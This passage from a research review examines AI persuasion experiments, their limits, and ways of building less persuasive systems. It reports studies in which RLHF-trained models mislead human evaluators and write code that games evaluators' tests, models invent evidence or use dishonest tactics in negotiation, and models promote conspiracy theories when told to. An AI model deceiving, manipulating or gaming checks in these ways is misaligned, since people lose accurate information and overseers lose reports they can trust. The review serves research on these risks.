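They then restricted the AI. They set targets of 51 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds, based on the debaters' averages in the first experiment. The delay was easy, since a program could hold each reply back for a randomly chosen time. Length was harder because models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day. If E is the length they wanted on average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already complete, the next target is

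(E − pM) / (1 − p).

If the model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, the formula would set a target of 45 words for the rest to bring the overall average back to 51.

The restricted AI averaged 55 words after 92 seconds, close to the coached debaters' 59 words after 110 seconds. Its lead over them was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This is the most direct test so far of whether AI persuades better than humans when both have the same time and number of words. The AI had no detectable advantage over coached champion debaters, but it would probably still persuade better than ordinary people. The restrictions reduced its persuasiveness by 4.2 points, and subtracting that from its 8.2-point lead over lay people leaves about 4. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different comparisons, but it fits with Salvi and colleagues' finding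 that GPT-4 could persuade better than untrained people while writing less than they did.

The experiment cannot show whether length or delay mattered more, because the researchers changed both together. A long wait might bore listeners or give them time to think of objections, while a short message leaves out evidence. Separating these effects would require two more versions of the AI, one that sends 294 words after a 92-second delay and one that sends 55 words at once. The second might regain some persuasiveness if it could use the time saved for more turns, but the platform ended every conversation after ten turns.

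The platform also limited the debaters' pace. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaigner at her own desk could paste in prepared paragraphs on common objections, and might send several times as many words. Nobody has tested how much of the gap this would close.

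### What the extra words contained

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words mattered because they contained more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

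Listeners' ratings support the same conclusion. When the AI had to slow down, its ratings for strength of argument and for how much listeners learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for how understood listeners felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 to 7 points.

As in the 2025 study, this evidence is correlational. A persuader who makes more claims may also be better organised or know the subject better. Even if the claims themselves matter, they might work in several ways. Each one could add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Listeners might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it.

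Each additional claim seems to add less than the one before. In the 2025 study, each claim was associated with about 0.30 extra points, and at that rate the AI would have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, instead of the 4.2 it did lose. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 12 to 37 is the same distance as going from 37 to 114. If that pattern continues, an AI that wrote even more would soon gain very little, particularly because the reader would run out of time to read it.

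Claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The results also conflict with Liu and colleagues' suggestion about confident language, because the AI systems in these experiments used fewer extreme words than the people did and were still more persuasive.

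### Asking for money

Listeners give up nothing by changing their attitude, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in the earlier experiments.

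Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence, compared with the control group. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points, which is 14.7 points less than Claude (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of listeners who gave something was 6 points higher with Claude, and those who gave also gave more.

Claude's instructions differed from those in the attitude experiments. Earlier work had suggested that filling a conversation with information is a poor way to get people to act, so the researchers told Claude to focus on what an individual donation achieves. The best way to change attitudes may therefore work poorly for changing behaviour, and whoever writes the instructions has to choose which approach to use.

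None of the listeners in this experiment talked to a slowed-down AI, so we can't tell from the donations whether speed was responsible. The stakes were also very low, since giving away some of a £1 bonus received minutes earlier is much easier than signing up for a monthly payment, which is what charities usually want canvassers to secure.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again, and 2,782 from the attitude experiments answered the same questions a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

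AI kept its lead over the human persuaders, but only about a seventh of its immediate effect remained, and the humans' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, listeners received a second £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the listeners gave.

Because the effect decays, a conversation on the eve of an election might matter a good deal, while the same conversation the previous winter would do little unless something reinforced it. Repeated conversations might build on one another, or the AI's advantage might shrink each time, as Claude's lead did with each question in Liu and colleagues' quiz. No one has yet measured this over months.

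### People the experiments left out

The listeners were volunteers from an online panel who earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to talk. People who turn canvassers away would probably also close a chat window. Within this pool, AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined.

Every persuader was a stranger to the listener, so none had the advantage that a friend, doctor or colleague would have. The human experts did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, any of whom might do better than debaters. Debaters train mostly to win over judges, who have a duty to listen to both sides.

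The restriction to text matters especially if speed explains the result. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds could say them in about 22 seconds at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words per minute. An AI with a voice could not go much faster, because listeners have to follow it. If its lead over experts comes from the quantity of text, most of that lead should disappear in spoken conversation, where both sides speak at about the same rate. People could also draw on their tone of voice and, in person, their presence. Hackenburg and colleagues warn against expecting too much from this, because studies of political messages have found video only slightly more persuasive than text. Still, the finding that AI beats experts applies only to typed conversation until someone tests the spoken version.

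### Whether people argue back

Listeners in these experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. People who know their partner is an AI may behave differently, which could give a model an advantage unrelated to its ability.

*From People to Prompts* (2026), by the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino, describes experiments he ran with a colleague, S. Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

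Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to persuade a machine. In pilot studies, many described AI as having no real opinions, or as having fixed ones that argument could not change. They therefore put less effort into defending their own view and became more open to the other one. Salvi and colleagues had also noticed that participants moved further towards opponents they took to be AI, although some may have guessed "AI" because the arguments had been good.

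Other evidence suggests the effect does not appear everywhere. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college tuition, introducing itself as an AI to some people and as a human to others. The conversations moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, but the difference in persuasion between the two introductions was 0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.033. Perhaps people defend their political views no matter who is arguing with them, but are willing to let a chatbot persuade them about exercise.

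If Tomaino is right about the cause, this advantage depends on what people believe about machines. It would presumably weaken if chatbots often conceded a point, and a company could decide whether its chatbot concedes.

### One listener or ten thousand

Faster persuasion can mean changing one person's mind in less time or persuading many people at once, and the speed test also helps separate the two.

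When an AI tries to persuade one person, her reading speed soon becomes the limit. The 1,760 words in six AI messages take more than seven minutes to read at average speed, and she also has to think and write her replies. A model that generated text a thousand times faster would save her less than a second per message.

Talking to many people at once has no such limit. At 14 minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take one person about 2,333 hours, or 58 weeks of 40 hours. An AI system could hold them all at the same time and finish in 14 minutes if everyone were online together. This would require about 28,000 tokens a second, assuming six messages of 294 words per conversation and no additional reasoning. That is a tiny fraction of the 20 billion a second that Epoch AI calculated for Nvidia's latest chips.

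People can also work in parallel. A hundred canvassers could hold the same 10,000 conversations in about 23 hours each, but at the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, the total would be about £327,000. Chen and colleagues paid around five cents per conversation to run their chatbot. Even if longer conversations with a more expensive model cost ten times as much, 10,000 of them would cost $5,000.

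This second kind of speed does not require a model to be better than a person. An AI limited to 55 words and a 92-second delay was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Its owner could run 10,000 copies, whereas the researchers had 43 coached debaters. Nearly every design, including a brain emulation, can also be copied.

### Getting people to listen

All of the experiments began with someone who had agreed to have a conversation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that starting this way skips the hardest part, which is getting someone's attention.

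Chen and colleagues' framework paper follows an older account in political science in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. To measure the first step, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot about politics. One advertisement offered a dollar for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

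The researchers assumed that a conversation would raise support by 5 percentage points in the long run, based on the effect that remained after five weeks in their survey experiment. On that assumption, showing the advertisement to 8,253 people changed about four minds. A chatbot twice as persuasive would change about seven, as would the original chatbot if another 73 people talked to it. In this setting, the difference in persuasiveness between a canvasser and the best AI would change about as many minds as a slightly better advertisement.

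The paper estimates the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person. A conversation cost $2.39 to $3.68, depending on how the researchers recruited people, which works out to $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. For an ordinary campaign video, the paper assumes five cents per viewing and an effect of 0.05 percentage points, which works out to $100. Simon quotes almost the same figures from the published version and concludes that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory.

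The comparison depends heavily on two assumptions. People in an experiment watch a campaign video attentively because the researchers ask them to, so its effect in real life should be smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of the experimental effect would remain, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would lower the video's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot's. The researchers did not reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way, although they noticed that people who came through Meta were less engaged than those in the survey experiments. If the chatbot's real effect were half as large, its cost would rise to between $96 and $148 per persuaded voter.

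Newer models would shift the figures in the other direction. The chatbots in the framework paper used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and neither was more persuasive than the videos, but newer models beat campaign videos in the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues. A larger effect lowers the cost per voter proportionally, but it doesn't increase the number of people willing to talk.

The number of people who can be reached limits the total number of votes more than the cost does. The survey panel the researchers used had about 110,000 active members in the United States, enough for roughly 5,500 votes if all of them took part. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults, half the adults in the country, might produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. This could decide a close election, but the researchers think the response might be lower for an advertiser that was not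 a university.

An organisation that already has people's attention would not need to advertise. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. These people start the conversations themselves, often to ask for advice, and they come back. The companies that run such assistants spend almost nothing to reach a listener, and the main limit on persuasion is what they have trained and instructed their models to do.

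## Whether a capable AI could be built to persuade poorly

The most direct way to test whether persuasiveness depends on design is to try to build a highly capable system that persuades poorly. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, lay people moved listeners 4.7 points, and AI moved them 8.2 points more than lay people did. A current system would therefore have to lose nearly two thirds of its effect to persuade no better than an untrained person in a text chat.

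A system might fail to persuade people for any of four reasons:

1. It lacks the skill, so it argues badly even when it tries.

2. It has the skill but declines to use it, as an honest surgeon declines to talk a healthy patient into an operation.

3. Something outside the model holds it back, such as a filter that blocks its messages or a program that delays them.

4. It never talks to people, because its output goes only to other programs.

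A capable AI would refute the claim that every capable AI persuades better than people only if it lacked the skill to do so, though the other three arrangements might protect the public just as well. If a few hundred extra training examples can make a poor persuader argue well, it probably had most of the skill already.

### Leaving out training on approval

Many companies train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training favours the replies it scores highly. Raters can only reward what looks right to them, so RLHF may teach a model to be convincing even if nobody intends that.

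*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The reward for the programs imitated human evaluators, who mostly ran a few simple tests. The researchers gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and paid them more for judging correctly.

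Training raised people's approval rate for the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share that were correct. People accepted wrong answers to the questions 65% of the time after one version of the training, up from 41%, and wrong programs 48% of the time, up from 30%. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Both models are old and had only about 7 billion weights, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

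Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically when such training makes a related fault worse. Sycophancy, in their sense, is agreeing with a user's false belief. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in a share p of its replies, and every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correction. After training, the share is

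p e^β / (p e^β + 1 − p).

A model that used to agree 30% of the time agrees 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. One that used to agree only 1% of the time still agrees less than 3% of the time at β = 1, so the fault grows most where the model's replies were already mixed. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies has a similar effect. If each of 12 candidates has a 30% chance of agreeing, there is a 98.6% chance that at least one will agree, and the reward model will choose it.

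Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing by just enough to stop sycophancy from rising, which would be one point in this example. Unlike persuasion, sycophancy leaves the user's opinion unchanged, but in both cases the training rewards a reply for how well people receive it.

Leaving out approval training would remove one source of persuasive skill, but the model would probably still be able to persuade. Before RLHF, evaluators already approved 30 to 47% of the wrong outputs from Wen and colleagues' models. Any model that learns from human writing will also have processed many sermons, advertisements and closing speeches.

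### Rewarding correct answers

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right or the program passed every test. Correctness improved, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. People accepted wrong outputs from these models much less often than from models trained on human approval.

People who judged the programs became more confident and better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. In the other task, people generally found the explanations of the answers unconvincing and often said they were unsure, because the reward did not favor better explanations.

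In this small example, capability improved while persuasiveness barely changed. But it used only 160 questions for each task, and neither model was highly capable. The training also did not remove any persuasive skill the models already had.

Developers cannot train a model for correctness in ethics, because no program can check the answers. If they ask philosophers to grade the model's moral arguments, the training will favour arguments that convince philosophers, whether or not the arguments are sound.

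A developer could reward a model for failing to change people's minds. But a model that was unable to persuade would earn the same reward as one that was able to but held back, so the developer could not tell from the reward which one the training had produced.

### Refusals and rules about truth

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a text conversation with a model that argued for or against it. The researchers measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

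| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference to GPT-4o, which tried to promote the assigned conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracies by about three fifths and did not clearly reduce its success at arguing against them. With that instruction, it did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it still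 had nearly two thirds of the standard model's effect. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points, so GPT-5.2 was clearly able to persuade people, but it usually did not use that ability to promote conspiracies. Three other recent models, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, usually complied, so capable models do not automatically refuse.

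These experiments had no control group that talked about something else, because earlier work had found almost no change in such groups. They also included only people who were undecided about a theory, so committed believers and sceptics might respond differently.

Refusals can fail, and anyone who has a model's weights can train them away. A rule about accuracy also does little in disputes that are not mainly about facts. A model could argue for or against a higher minimum wage without making a false statement.

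Developers have started to address manipulation in their model cards, which describe a model and its tests, and in their model specs, which set out how a model should behave. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites such documents from Meta and Anthropic in 2024 and from OpenAI in 2025 that mention harmful manipulation or related ideas. The paper adds that methods for measuring manipulation remain limited. Without good measurements, a company cannot easily show that its model follows a rule against manipulation. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that models from different companies vary greatly in what they will do.

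### Slowing the system down

Restricting the AI to human message length and writing speed removed its lead over coached debaters. In a 2026 Falling Walls interview, *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg calls this "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on".

The restrictions are external and don't change the model's skill. They cut its persuasiveness by about 30%, which is far from making it a poor persuader. The slowed AI still moved listeners about as far as the coached debaters, who moved them 9.7 points, roughly twice as far as lay people did. The restrictions cannot affect the claim that AI persuades better in the same time and with the same number of words, because both sides already have the same limits in that comparison.

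Slowing an AI down could also make it harder to recognise as an AI, which might appeal to a campaign that did not disclose its chatbots. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the restrictions raised listeners' ratings of how human their partner seemed by 7.5 points out of 100.

Applying the limits to everything would greatly inconvenience ordinary users. At 51 words per message and 92 seconds between messages, a 1,000-word explanation of a medical diagnosis would take 20 messages and about half an hour. A company could slow down only political conversations or sales talk, but it would need a way to recognise them, and an explanation of a tax proposal can also be an argument for it. An operator who runs an open model can leave out the delay.

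### Proofs, code and measurements

A developer could also build a system that does not converse. For example, it could output only mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a program could check each step. The program would reject an invalid proof, however eloquent it was.

Training an AI to write code is a less secure way to keep it unpersuasive if people judge the code. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to win human approval, its programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, and the evaluator was certain it was correct. A system can therefore convince people without writing an argument, and an automatic test suite is a better safeguard than a quick human inspection.

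Measurements can also mislead if the system chooses which ones to report, much as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example chooses which tests to order. A laboratory system that must report the same 20 blood values for every patient is much less able to influence a doctor than one that selects the five most interesting.

A model's restricted output does not show everything the model can do. If engineers let a leading language model output only formal proofs, it will no longer persuade anybody, but it will presumably keep its persuasive skill. A system trained only on formal proofs might lack that skill, but it would fall far short of skilled people at most cognitive tasks.

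A better candidate would be a system that could design bridges, predict chemical reactions, schedule trains and write software, but had never trained on human conversation. Whether it counted as highly capable would depend on how many of the listed tasks involve dealing with people. The leading general systems all learned from human writing, so they don't show whether such a system is possible.

### Whether persuasion can be separated from explanation

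The main objection is that persuasion consists of abilities that a useful system needs. A physics teacher whose pupil thinks heavy objects always fall faster has to know the physics, find out why the pupil thinks so, and choose an example that will make the mistake obvious. A fraudster also has to know his subject, understand his victim, and choose good examples. A developer who removed these abilities to make an AI bad at fraud would also make it bad at teaching.

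Some evidence supports this objection. Conversations full of factual claims change attitudes most, and Hackenburg says in the Falling Walls interview that talking to an AI can raise people's political knowledge as effectively as an internet search. His team also found that listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If a good explanation and a good deception feel the same to the listener, the same skills may produce both.

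Defenders of separation can reply that explaining well is different from winning agreement to a falsehood, so developers can measure and train the two separately. A test could have a model argue for both true and false statements and record how much agreement it gains for each. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, where nearly all the conspiracy theories were false, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate sharply reduced its success at promoting the theories but not at debunking them. Without that instruction, and with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

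An instruction changes only how a model uses its ability. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate honest from dishonest persuasion through training. They had small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, play prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each prosecutor had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, to convict. Each also had a fixed set of evidence, so invented evidence was easy to identify.

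When the reward depended almost entirely on the juror's change of belief, the 8-billion-weight model's average effect on a sceptical juror rose from 0.37 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 means certainty of guilt. The models invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six afterwards.

Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic a model used. This cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but persuasion improved by only about 26%, compared with more than 130% for the 8-billion-weight model without the penalty. The comparison is rough because the penalised models also had written guidance on tactics. First training the 8-billion-weight model on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini worked better, cutting these tactics by 60% and improving persuasion by 49%.

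Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercion, such as pressing the juror to update her belief. Distortion of the facts was harder to remove. Models taught to recognise invented evidence became almost perfect at spotting it but used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

These results suggest that capability and persuasiveness can be partly separated. A developer can make a model less willing to win by dishonest means, which also makes it somewhat less persuasive. But the penalised models still persuaded better than they had before training, and nobody has shown that a highly capable model can explain things clearly and yet be a poor persuader in general. That may be impossible when the claim is true and the evidence is good, since explaining the evidence clearly is often enough to change someone's mind. Wei and colleagues' juror was also an AI, so the trade-off might be different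 with people.

### Regaining the skill

A capable system that lacked persuasive skill might still be able to train itself to persuade, or build another system to do it. Wei and colleagues' experiment suggests that this might take few resources, since it used 1,121 court cases and 100 rounds of training, and needed no human listeners. If skill learned against an AI juror carried over to people, a system that could write training code and use enough computing power might learn to persuade people without ever practising on them.

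The training might not work, since the reward model that picked replies for three commercial models did not make them more persuasive to people. The system would also need its owner's permission to do the training. Still, the system might regain the skill, which is a good reason not to rely on its absence as a permanent safeguard.

### Why companies may build persuaders anyway

Wei and colleagues point out that companies now train models to negotiate and to run businesses, both of which require persuasion. They cite a business simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which Claude Opus 5 used dishonest tactics on suppliers to get better prices. A developer who left out all such training would give up some skills that customers want from an AI agent.

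The effects can also spread beyond the task. Wei and colleagues trained models only as prosecutors, but the models also invented more facts when they played a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. For the 8-billion-weight model, the number of inventions more than doubled. So a company that trained an assistant to close sales might also get one that made up facts in conversations about health.

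A few leading companies also cannot keep persuasive AI off the market by making their own models poor persuaders. A campaign could take an open model and add the persuasion training those companies left out, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did with Llama in their 2025 study.
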